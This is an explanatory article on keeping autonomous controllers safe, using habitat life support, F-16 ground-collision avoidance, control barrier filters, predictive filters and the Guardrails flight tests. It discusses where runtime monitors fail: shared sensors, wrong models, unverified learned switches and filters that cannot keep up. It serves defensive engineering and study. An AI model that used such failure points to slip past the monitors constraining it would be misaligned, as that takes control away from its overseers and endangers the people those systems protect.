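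The equipment also limited what the agent could detect. To save money, the team chose pumps that did not report their speed, so the agent took three to five minutes to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump had carried out a command. Staff sometimes needed to override the agent. When they cleared the bacteria's tubes by hand, the pressure often fell low enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The engineers added a button that suspended the shutdown for 20 minutes but left the warning on. The override expired by itself so that nobody could leave the protection off by mistake.

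For much of the test, engineers did the planner's job. The four units mostly reacted to the water they received, so they needed little joint planning. But about halfway through, staff were coming in at night and at weekends to blow excess growth out of the tubes, which clogged when the staff were late. They asked for a scheduler, which checked the pressure in each tube every hour and chose which to clear. By the end it was clearing one tube an hour, day and night. Bonasso and colleagues say the bacteria would not have survived the second half of the test without it.

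### Why the space station kept simple controllers

The International Space Station recycles its air and water without an agent of this kind. Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, traces NASA's plans for automatic life support back to the 1960s. Engineers expected the station to have supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the settings of the separate controllers to suit the whole system. They found this infeasible during design work in the early 1990s, so each piece of equipment kept its own conventional controller. NASA expected to upgrade the station later, but problems in orbit led it to concentrate on making the individual units more reliable and easier to maintain.

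Even limited automation proved difficult. The 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required it to detect faults, isolate the failed part and restore the function automatically. NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too hard to implement. Jones points out that carmakers have improved their automation over decades and about a billion vehicles, whereas only one such life-support system has operated in space. Engineers had few chances to redesign it and learn from the results.

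In a 2003 paper that Jones summarises in his history, he and Richard Boulanger had already argued that simple, low-level methods can control life support adequately, and that advanced control adds complexity without clearly adding reliability. Boulanger and Overland (2004), in *Control System Architectures, Technologies, and Concepts*, cite estimates from Honeywell and Boeing that software accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the effort in developing complex control systems. In *The System Complexity Metric (SCM) Explains Systems Design*, Jones claims that complexity correlates with failure rate. That correlation cannot settle whether simple control is better, because more complex systems usually do more. Jones also says in that paper that arranging a system as a hierarchy makes its complexity easier for people to manage, which favours layers.

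The disagreement can be put as a simple inequality. Let f be the rate of dangerous failures with simple controllers alone, c the share of those failures that extra layers would catch in time, and a the rate at which the layers would cause dangerous failures themselves. The layers improve safety only if

cf > a

The water test showed both effects. The agent caught a failed pump, but failures in the control system also killed the bacteria and ruined the membranes. Nobody ran the same equipment for as long with simple controllers, so the test cannot show which side of the inequality was larger. It does suggest that a can fall with use, since the network failures did no further damage once the watchdog timers were in place. Freed and colleagues similarly describe a long history of use as perhaps the best single source of trust in complex software.

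Supporters of supervisory control argue that simple controllers will not be enough for future habitats. In *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems*, Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2005) say that fully integrated life support needs higher-level models and strategies as well as basic control. In *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005) illustrate this need with an imagined fault in a four-person lunar base.

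In their example, the carbon dioxide removal unit begins to use more power, and its own controller compensates by adjusting the heater, blower and pumps. By day ten the unit is still getting worse, because it has a restricted outlet and a leak. The next controller up reduces the running time of two connected units. With the two-week lunar night approaching, a supervisory controller then predicts that the air will become unacceptable unless the unit gets much more energy. The planner proposes a two-day repair and moves a surface excursion from day 18 to day 20. The commander rejects this because the excursion includes a date-dependent experiment, which the planner's model does not contain. In the final plan, the crew skips exercise until after the excursion and then repairs the unit.

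Separate controllers could make the first adjustment, but none of them could trade exercise against electricity. A crew with good displays could make that trade. On the station, mission control can also help, but on the way to Mars a radio signal can take more than 20 minutes each way. Unlike EO-1, the example also gives precedence to decisions at the top. That works for choosing goals, but a safe agent would still need lower layers that can block a dangerous command from above.

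Biswas and colleagues also argue that better control saves mass by allowing smaller tanks. In their simulation, the tank holding captured carbon dioxide never contained more than 1.4 kg, about eight hours of the crew's output. But with smaller stores, a failure would harm the crew sooner, so a habitat designed around a supervisory agent would depend on it more heavily. Jones accepts that more complete recycling and smaller stores would require more capable control. Whether to use an agent therefore depends partly on how much spare capacity a mission can carry. With large reserves and help from Earth, simple controllers and human planning look adequate. Without those, the case for an agent is stronger, but its errors would have more serious consequences.

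More recent work has mostly focused on understanding and diagnosing faults. Jones describes a 2018 design for deep space that combines four levels of control with software that calculates the likely causes of a fault. *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) examines how the station's recycling units depend on one another. *Enhancing spaceflight autonomy with machine learning* (Mayer and Olthoff, 2025) addresses fault detection, and *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues, 2026) addresses fault response. Other researchers have trained life-support controllers by trial and error in simulation.

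Some future habitats will stand empty between crews. UC Davis' *NASA Environmental Control and Life Support System* describes a research institute that aims to develop a habitat that can maintain itself without residents. An agent's mistakes in an empty habitat could not hurt anyone aboard, although no one would be there to take over from it. Engineers could build up a long record of the system's operation before a crew's lives depended on it, much as NASA tried the EO-1 agent after the satellite's main mission.

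### When every layer uses the same wrong model

Multiple checks give less protection if they all rely on the same information. On EO-1, the planner and the executive both acted on one database record that wrongly showed the Prudhoe Bay image as unprepared, so neither caught the error. The team also used software to generate redundant checks. This makes mistakes in writing individual checks less likely, but an error in the model used to generate them would appear in all of them.

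The planner's limits were not entirely separate from fault protection either. When the team wrote the planner's constraints, they consulted the documents listing the flight software's fault monitors, because acceptable operations should not trigger those monitors. This was sensible, but a wrong limit in those documents could have ended up in the planner too, which is a form of common-cause failure.

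Suppose the cabin's planner changes beds every two hours because its model is set for four people. Each bed can absorb only what four people produce in that time, about 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide. Three visitors arrive, and nobody updates the model. Seven people fill a bed in about 69 minutes, so the plant removes nothing for the remaining 51 minutes and the carbon dioxide pressure rises by about 1.1 mmHg. The next bed has no spare capacity to bring it down. If the pressure starts at 2 mmHg, it passes 3 mmHg before the first bed change and 4 mmHg before the second.

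All the checks on the bed change would still pass. The schedule would match the planner's model, the executive would confirm that each valve had moved, and real-time control would find no vent open at the wrong time. At least one layer would need information from outside the model to catch the error.

Tran and colleagues recommend checking more than one data point. For one EO-1 instrument, a reading showed whether the cover was open or closed, and another showed how far it had opened. Similarly, if the pressure entering the water system's final unit was too low to indicate flow, the agent checked the pumps and valves upstream before concluding that no water was coming. In the cabin, a carbon dioxide sensor at the bed's outlet would show that the bed had filled early, regardless of the crew size in the model. The executive would have to use that reading, rather than the planner's timetable,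 to decide when to change beds.

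## Switching to a trusted backup controller

An independent carbon dioxide reading protects the crew only if something can act on it when the agent does not. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex, unverified one. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1994 proposal for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

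A Simplex system has four parts. The primary controller normally chooses the actions. The backup controller performs less well, but it is simple enough to verify. A monitor compares the system's state with a safety boundary, and a switch connects one controller or the other to the equipment. In the example cabin, the primary controller would be the whole layered agent. The backup controller could run a second, smaller air plant, swapping two filter beds on a fixed timetable. This plant would need its own beds and fan, because changing controllers cannot free a stuck valve.

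*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that this design is attractive because engineers have to prove only that the backup, monitor and switch work. That proof gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and updating the primary controller does not invalidate it. The primary controller can be a neural network or even a person. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the primary controller, because they see runtime assurance as adding to that confidence rather than replacing it.

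### Why the switch must come before the limit

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The safe set contains only those from which the available control can keep the system within its limits from then on.

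In a Simplex system, the backup is the available control, so the safe set depends on what the backup can do. Suppose a car's emergency brake slows it by *a* metres per second every second, and a wall is *d* metres ahead. The car is in the safe set only while its speed is at most √(2*ad*). If *a* is 8 and *d* is 50, that limit is 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h. Worn brakes would reduce *a* and therefore shrink the safe set.

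For the cabin, let L be the limit on the partial pressure of carbon dioxide and r the rate at which the pressure rises once removal stops. Let D be the total delay between the pressure reaching the switching threshold and the backup removing the gas as fast as the crew produce it. If the monitor triggers at pressure s, the pressure climbs by a further rD before the backup takes effect. To keep the peak from exceeding L, the highest acceptable threshold is

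s = L − rD

If the monitor needs half an hour to confirm a rise and the backup's beds take an hour to warm up, the delay is 1.5 hours. With a limit of 3 mmHg and the average rise of 0.73 mmHg an hour, the threshold is 3 − 0.73 × 1.5, or about 1.9 mmHg. If the monitor waited for 3 mmHg, the pressure would reach 4.1 mmHg before the backup began to hold it.

The threshold varies greatly with the delay and what the crew are doing. These figures, in mmHg, assume a perfect sensor and are rounded down.

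| Crew activity | Rise per hour | Threshold, 15-minute delay | Threshold, 1.5-hour delay | Threshold, 3-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four asleep | 0.46 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Average over a day | 0.73 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| One exercising hard, three at ordinary work | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 | None |

If the sensor can read low by up to e, every threshold drops by e, giving s = L − rD − e. An error of 0.3 mmHg lowers the 1.9 mmHg threshold to 1.6 mmHg.

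Even a threshold of 1.9 mmHg would be awkward, because the space station typically runs above 2 mmHg and a cabin normally at that level would always be on its backup. The agent could clean the air more thoroughly, but that takes more energy or bigger equipment. Shortening the delay is probably better. If the crew kept the backup's beds warm and the monitor also tracked fan speed, which drops before the pressure rises, the delay might fall to 15 minutes and the threshold could go up to 2.8 mmHg. Mission planners could also ban hard exercise while the backup is cold.

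The formula assumes that the backup can stop the rise once it is running. NASA's newer amine scrubber cannot quite keep up with the example crew at 2 mmHg. If its removal rate were fixed, the pressure would eventually pass 3 mmHg from any starting point, so the safe set would be empty. If the rate instead rose in proportion to the pressure, the scrubber would match the crew's output at about 2.25 mmHg, and the safe set would not be empty. Engineers therefore have to measure the backup's performance across a range of pressures before setting a threshold.

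### Reachability analysis

A single rate of rise is good enough for one well-mixed room. In a cabin with several rooms, partly full beds and a crew that moves around, the danger depends on many quantities at once. Reachability analysis calculates all the states a system could get to from its present one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that needs no threshold worked out in advance. Each time the primary controller proposes a command, the monitor does the following:

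1. It predicts the state that the command would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup taking over from that state.
3. It checks that the simulated system stays within every limit and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe, such as a car at rest or a cabin with clean air and a working bed.
4. It passes the command on if the check succeeds, and switches to the backup if it fails.

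If the simulation is accurate, the system can then never enter a state that the backup can't recover from. If the backup fails to find a new recovery plan, the system can follow the last one that passed the check.

Engineers can instead calculate the whole safe set beforehand and store its boundary. The onboard computer then has less to do, but the calculation becomes impractical as the number of quantities describing the system grows. Simulating during operation works better for complicated systems, although its predictions get less accurate further into the future.

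When some quantities are uncertain, the monitor must account for a range of outcomes. Suppose the cabin sensor reads 1.2 mmHg and could be wrong by 0.3 either way. The crew might all be asleep, or one of them might be exercising hard. After a 1.5-hour delay with no removal, the pressure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.2 mmHg. The monitor must switch because 4.2 is over the limit, even though the average rise would take the pressure to only 2.3. Many methods also enclose the true range of states in a simpler shape, such as a box, which adds states that the system can never reach.

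Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that a common monitor design is unsafe. The monitor simulates the primary controller and switches to the backup only when it predicts a violation. By then the backup may be unable to prevent the violation, and simulating further ahead may only postpone the problem. Using the backup's safe set avoids this but can rule out harmless behaviour. For example, a cabin agent might let the pressure reach 2.5 mmHg shortly before a bed change that would bring it down again. A monitor with a threshold of 1.9 mmHg would interrupt the agent every time.

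In simulations of one car following another, Miller and colleagues measured how much this caution reduces the time the primary controller spends driving. With reachability analysis, the primary controller drove for only 12 to 19 per cent of the time. With a neural network trained to do the switching, it drove for 54 to 72 per cent, with no collisions. In a different scenario with an obstacle, it drove for 76 to 78 per cent of the time with reachability analysis and 49 to 54 per cent with the network. There was also a safety violation with reachability analysis in one of the three car-following set-ups, possibly because the cars started outside the safe set, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

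A learned switch puts an unverified component back into the part of the system that engineers were supposed to verify, a weakness these figures do not show. Miller and colleagues trained their switch with a collision penalty large enough to outweigh any possible reward. They prove that the best switching policy under that penalty is safe whenever a safe policy exists. But training may not find the best policy, and they chose among the trained networks by testing them.

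### Handing control back

The simplest rule is to return control to the primary controller as soon as the danger has passed. In the cabin, this could make the system switch back and forth. The backup would bring the pressure just below 1.9 mmHg and hand control back to an agent that was still faulty, the pressure would rise, and the backup would have to take over again. Each cycle would wear the valves and interrupt carbon dioxide removal.

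A latched system keeps the backup in control until it meets a separate release condition. Hobbs and colleagues suggest conditions such as a fixed time, a particular state of the system or a decision by a human operator. The cabin's rule might require a pressure below 1.5 mmHg, a successful check of the main plant and the crew's agreement. If the crew were asleep, the backup would stay in control until morning.

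*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes a drone on which NASA used conditions like these. After an intervention, the drone could resume its flight plan only if its navigation and speed readings were healthy, its waypoint list was valid and the pilot gave permission. It could land immediately without meeting any such conditions, so a fault in the checks could not block the most urgent response.

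### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the best-documented runtime assurance system in service, the primary controller is a human pilot. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the system, which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If that path, with a safety margin, would touch the ground on the system's digital terrain map, Auto GCAS takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

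In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The cabin monitor should switch early, but the designers of Auto GCAS wanted their system to switch as late as possible. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They also ranked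 "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can override it, switch it off or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying.

Before Auto GCAS, flying a working aircraft into the ground was the main cause of death among F-16 pilots. The news site DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes and 24 deaths in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may be from different times.

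These are strong results, because in each case the aircraft was heading for the ground and the backup manoeuvre worked. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of times it pulled up for no reason. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes describes its potential, which a count of saves cannot confirm. The system also cannot prevent some crashes, including those in which it is off or the aircraft is too slow. Many F-16s went without it for years. Verger reported in *Popular Science* that the Air Force expected to begin fitting it to more than 300 older F-16s in early 2022.

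Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for only seconds before returning it to the pilot, if the pilot is conscious by then. This makes its job easier in one respect than that of a cabin backup, which may have to keep people alive for days.

### Backups for neural networks and robots

Neural networks make the timing of a switch harder to guarantee. Nesti and colleagues explain that they run on graphics processors, which are fast on average but have highly variable response times. If the monitor shares a computer with the network, it may respond more slowly too, and the threshold has to allow for the longest possible delay. Nesti and colleagues therefore divide a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network, typically under Linux, and the other runs the sensors, motors, monitor and backup, typically under an operating system designed to meet deadlines. A program called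 a hypervisor keeps the two apart and reserves memory capacity so that a busy network interferes less with the monitor.

Nesti and colleagues tried this design on a small rover and on a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. For the pendulum, they could estimate the states from which the backup would restore balance. For the rover, they used simpler limits, of the kind that restrict speed or distance from obstacles. They report that the backup dealt effectively with the neural network's unsafe behaviour in both cases. However, no one's life depends on either machine's controller, and a rover can usually stop. In a cabin, a failure of the shared chip or its power supply would disable both controllers at once.

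Engineers can also run a safety system during real operations before giving it any power to intervene. On the NASA drone, the safety system only recorded its decisions for the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022. In 54 further flights, up to October 2023, it could order the autopilot to land, fly to an assigned landing point or hover. The hazards included virtual buildings and crowds, which the team added to an empty test range. Ancel and colleagues report that a final check, designed to reject commands the autopilot could not safely carry out, never had to reject one in flight, and that the team had tested this logic only in the laboratory.

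A recent satellite experiment has completed only the first of these stages. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026) describes a neural network that engineers trained by trial and error in simulation and then sent to a small satellite. The network controlled which way the satellite pointed, within a single orbit and without human help. Watchdogs checked for situations the network had not been verified to handle, and guardrails checked whether safety limits were near. Both ran in shadow mode, recording their decisions without carrying them out.

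The flight shows that a neural network can steer a real satellite for a short time. Shadow mode can also show whether a monitor would raise false alarms. But control never switched to a backup, so the flight did not test how long a handover takes or whether the backup could have recovered the satellite. The laboratory's announcement contains no performance figures.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) equips a wheeled inspection robot for nuclear sites with a monitor that has full power to intervene. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot. A separate safety agent has one rule, to stop the robot when an obstacle is within five centimetres. When it does so, a small program between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero.

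The team checked the safety agent with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of the agent's behaviour. They also proved that a model of the small program sends only zero-speed commands once it receives a stop request. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot came too close to walls and objects so often that the team adjusted its navigation settings. Even then, the safety agent had to step in several times. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They did not test it at a working nuclear site.

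The proof establishes only that if the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. It sets no deadline and does not cover errors in the laser scanner, which the safety agent shares with the navigation software. The fixed distance of five centimetres also does not account for delay. At half a metre per second, the robot would have a tenth of a second to detect the obstacle and brake. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing deadline and the shared hardware, and point out that stopping beside a hazard may not be safe.

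### Where the guarantee breaks down

Simplex guarantees that the system stays within its limits, provided that the backup works, the monitor and sensors are correct, and the model of the plant is accurate.

A backup that hardly ever runs can fail without anyone noticing. Its valves may seize, or someone may have used its absorbent for another job. Regular test runs would reveal such faults and show whether the start-up delay still matches what the engineers assumed. The backup must not create another hazard, for example by drawing so much power that the cabin fans stop. When two limits are at risk of being broken at once, separate backups may call for conflicting actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe one aircraft design that deals with the more critical danger first, even if this means flying into a forbidden area to avoid hitting the ground.

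The monitor must itself be checked, a problem Hobbs and colleagues express as "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need checking too. Supporters of Simplex keep the switching logic simple enough to verify thoroughly. This is realistic for a device that compares one pressure with one threshold, but much harder for a monitor that simulates an entire habitat. Even a monitor with correct logic can make the wrong decision if its readings are wrong. For example, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground if it received false attitude data, so it checks its inputs. A cabin monitor that shares a badly placed sensor with the agent will miss the same gas build-up, which is one reason to fit several sensors.

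An error in the model can make both the threshold and the backup inadequate. Suppose three visitors join the crew of four and nobody updates the monitor. With seven people, the pressure rises by about 1.28 mmHg an hour when removal stops. The monitor still switches at 1.9 mmHg, but the pressure reaches 3.8 mmHg before the backup starts. If the backup can handle only four people's output, the pressure then keeps rising by 0.55 mmHg an hour. To avoid this, engineers could size the backup and set the threshold for the largest number of people the vehicle can hold. For seven people and the same delay, the threshold would be about 1.1 mmHg.

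Even a flawless switch helps only until the backup runs out. The example crew need at least 4.5 kg of lithium hydroxide a day, so 45 kg would last them ten days at most. That may be enough time for a crew near Earth to repair the main plant or go home, but covering a 200-day flight to Mars would take at least 900 kg. A backup with reusable beds would avoid that weight, but it would have more parts that could fail and would be harder to verify.

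Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can meet the requirements by itself, because the extra components add cost and new ways to fail. Their advice bears on the dispute over whether life support needs an agent. If the backup could run the cabin for the whole mission without using too much power or too many supplies, it might as well do so from the start. The case for Simplex is strongest when the backup can keep the crew safe for longer than any likely repair would take, but is too wasteful for everyday use.

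## Correcting unsafe commands before they are carried out

A Simplex switch replaces the whole agent even when only one of its commands is slightly wrong. If the agent commands too little carbon dioxide removal, the crew also lose the agent's planning of power, fans and bed changes. A safety filter corrects the command instead. For each command, it finds the nearest one that keeps the system in its safe set and sends that to the equipment, so a command that is already safe goes through unchanged.

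Suppose the carbon dioxide pressure in the example cabin is 2.8 mmHg, and the agent tries to save power by removing only 0.08 kg of the gas an hour. If safety requires at least 0.15 kg an hour, the filter raises the command to 0.15, and the agent still controls everything else. When the agent sets several things at once, such as two fans and a heater, the filter usually picks the safe combination with the smallest sum of squared changes from the agent's settings. Engineers must choose how to scale those changes, because a 10 per cent cut in fan speed may matter more to the crew than a 10 per cent cut in heating.

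### Control barrier functions

A filter needs a quick test of whether a command is safe. One common test uses a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. On the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition forbids any further decrease. Further inside, h may shrink, but only by a fraction α of its current value per unit of time. If h starts at h₀, it can never fall below h₀e^(−αt), which stays positive however long the system runs.

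In the cabin, the simplest choice for h is the gap between the pressure and its limit, h = pmax − p. Since pmax is constant, h falls exactly as fast as p rises, so dh/dt = −k(G − u). Putting this into the condition gives

−k(G − u) ≥ −α(pmax − p)

and rearranging it gives the removal rate that the filter must insist on:

u ≥ G − α(pmax − p)/k

With a limit of 3 mmHg, α at 0.5 per hour and an average crew output of 0.173 kg of CO2 an hour, the plant must remove at least 0.05 kg an hour at 2 mmHg, 0.15 kg at 2.8 mmHg and 0.17 kg at the limit. Below about 1.5 mmHg, the filter lets the agent turn removal off. If the agent always removes only the minimum, the gap between the CO2 level and the limit halves about every 83 minutes.

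The value of α determines how early the filter acts. At 2 per hour, the filter would not intervene until the pressure reached about 2.6 mmHg. This would give the agent more freedom, but the plant would have to increase its removal rate much faster near the limit.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such conditions with performance goals in a single quadratic program, an optimisation problem that minimises a sum of squares subject to linear conditions. A controller can solve it quickly as it runs. The researchers intended the method mainly for cars.

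### When the scrubber cannot keep up

For h to count as a control barrier function, at every state in the safe set the equipment must have a command available that meets the condition. The cabin's h meets this requirement only if the scrubber can remove gas as fast as the crew produce it, because the formula requires u to be at least G at the limit.

NASA's newer amine scrubber removes only 0.154 kg of carbon dioxide an hour at 2 mmHg. If that rate were fixed, no available command would meet the condition once the carbon dioxide pressure exceeded about 2.84 mmHg. The filter could only run the scrubber at full power while the pressure rose by 0.08 mmHg an hour, passing 3 mmHg two hours later. Under the formula, the agent could have run the scrubber gently until the pressure reached 2.84 mmHg, wasting time that the crew needed.

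*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a suitable function h as the main difficulty with the method. A limit such as 3 mmHg is easy to write down, but it is hard to find an h that allows for what the equipment can do, especially in a complicated system. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, if any controller can keep the system inside a set, the function h that defines the set is a control barrier function. The condition therefore does not exclude any set that a controller could keep the system inside, but engineers still have to find such a set.

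### Predictive filters

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposed a predictive filter that searches for a safe continuation each time the agent issues a command, so designers don't have to describe the whole safe set in advance. The filter plans a sequence of commands over a fixed period, such as the next six hours. The first command must be as close as possible to the agent's, and the sequence must keep the system within every limit and end in a small set of states that a simple controller can keep safe. The filter sends only the first command to the equipment and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last one that worked, and the simple controller takes over when that plan ends.

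Suppose the cabin's plant can remove at most 0.30 kg of carbon dioxide an hour, and a crew member will exercise hard from 15:00 to 16:00. The crew give off about 0.43 kg during that hour, so the carbon dioxide pressure rises by more than 0.5 mmHg even with the plant at full power. A barrier filter that checks only the present moment might allow 2.8 mmHg at 15:00, and the pressure would pass the 3 mmHg limit about 22 minutes later. A predictive filter whose model includes the exercise schedule would have the plant bring the pressure below about 2.45 mmHg before the exercise starts.

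The search takes much more computation than a barrier condition. Simulating one fixed backup manoeuvre takes less than the search, but Kim and colleagues point out that it can make a filter as overcautious as a Simplex monitor. The filter intervenes whenever the backup could not recover, even if the agent's plan would have been safe.

One method they review, called gatekeeper, reduces this problem by testing many possible times for switching to the backup and choosing the latest one that still allows a safe recovery. Kim and colleagues prove that it lets the agent continue everywhere that a filter testing only the next moment would, and sometimes elsewhere too. But gatekeeper must predict the agent's commands until the switch, which may be difficult if the agent is malfunctioning.

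### Shields

Some rules concern the order of events rather than a quantity such as pressure. A shield enforces such rules by blocking actions that would break them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build a shield automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen.

A shield could enforce the rule against opening a bed's vent while its cabin valve is open by checking only the next command, but other rules require it to look ahead. Suppose one bed must always be absorbing, and a full bed must be open to space for an hour before it goes back into service. If the bed in use has 50 minutes of capacity left and nobody has started clearing the other, the crew are certain to be without a working bed for ten minutes. The shield must therefore ensure that clearing starts while the bed in use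 has at least an hour of capacity left.

The three kinds of filter need different information.

| Filter | What engineers must supply | What the computer does for each command |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | A model of how commands change the state, and an h whose condition the equipment can always meet | Solves a small problem about the present moment |
| Predictive filter | A model that stays accurate over the whole planning period, and a small set of safe end states with a controller for them | Plans a full sequence of commands |
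| Shield | Logical rules, and a simplified model of where each action leads | Checks whether the action is allowed and blocks it if not |

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a predictive filter moves work from the design stage to the running system. This could suit a cabin, where the pressure changes over hours and a computer can spend a minute planning, but a fast aircraft allows far less time.

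### Guardrails on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called Guardrails on the VISTA, a modified F-16. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They completed 14 tests in five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits the filter enforced.

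Guardrails continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes h from the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It does not solve for the nearest safe command. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to zero when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to one at the edge of the safe set. This takes less computing than solving an optimisation problem. But λ depends only on the aircraft's state, so near the edge Guardrails also alters commands that would have been safe.

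In the first test, the filter had to keep the g-force between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick to command far more. The filter capped the command at 4 g, but the measured force exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft crossed neither. The pilot kept partial control throughout.

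The next test used a geofence, an invisible boundary. The pilot flew straight at it, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the boundary, but Guardrails had almost complete control and kept the aircraft parallel. In later tests, including a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits, Guardrails enforced several limits at once. It sometimes had to roll the aircraft in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and above the floor, but again slightly exceeded its g-force limits at times.

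Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, with the filter enforcing the limits in every test. That is fair for altitude and the geofence, but the g-force limit held only approximately. They also report two weaknesses: the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup, and the filter began to act well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor. A stronger response would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

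The tests are good evidence that a barrier-based filter can work on a fast, complicated machine, even when someone is determined to defeat it, but they did not involve an AI pilot. In theory the guarantee holds whoever or whatever issues the commands, though a neural network might issue rapid or unusual sequences that a human would not. The magazine Aerospace America reports that 3Laws Robotics and the Test Pilot School began a project in July 2025 to extend Guardrails to AI agents, and that its first phase used an AI pilot in simulation. Independent tests would also be valuable, because Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws.

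### Five spacecraft inspecting a sixth

Filtering commands is harder when several agents share the same space. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) describes a simulation of five small spacecraft inspecting a sixth that did not manoeuvre. The inspectors had to avoid collisions, slow down as they approached, stay within a kilometre and keep their sensors pointed away from the Sun. They also had to stay on paths that would keep them from hitting anything for 500 seconds if their thrusters lost power.

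For collisions, the barrier function resembles the formula for a car braking before a wall. It keeps the approach speed below √(2ad), where d is the remaining distance and a is the acceleration the thrusters can guarantee after allowing for orbital motion. This h accounts for the equipment's limits, unlike the pressure gap used for the cabin.

Dunlap and colleagues compared one central filter for all five inspectors with a separate filter on each. Each separate filter had access to every inspector's position and speed but not to the other inspectors' commands. In a 3,000-second simulation, an aggressive controller commanded all five to move into the centre and then out beyond the permitted distance. The inspectors stayed within every limit under both designs.

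The team then ran each design from the same 2,000 random starting positions for 500 seconds. The central filter succeeded every time, but the separate filters failed in 181 runs (9.05 per cent). All these failures involved a rule that no inspector may be where pointing its sensor at another inspector would also point it at the Sun. Each filter relied on its own spacecraft being able to use its full acceleration to obey the rule. A spacecraft could not always use full acceleration when it also had to obey conflicting limits, and the other filters did not allow for this. Without the rule, the separate filters also succeeded in all 2,000 runs.

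A central filter solved the problem here, but every inspector would then depend on one computer and its radio links. Relaxing the rule would keep the spacecraft independent but could blind a sensor. No primary controller issued commands in the 2,000 runs, so the runs tested whether the filters could recover from awkward positions, not whether they could correct a dangerous agent's commands.

A habitat could have the same problem. If two modules each had a filter for their own air plant, and each filter was designed as if it could draw full power from a shared supply, the filters could work correctly on their own but fail when both were in use.

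### When the model is wrong

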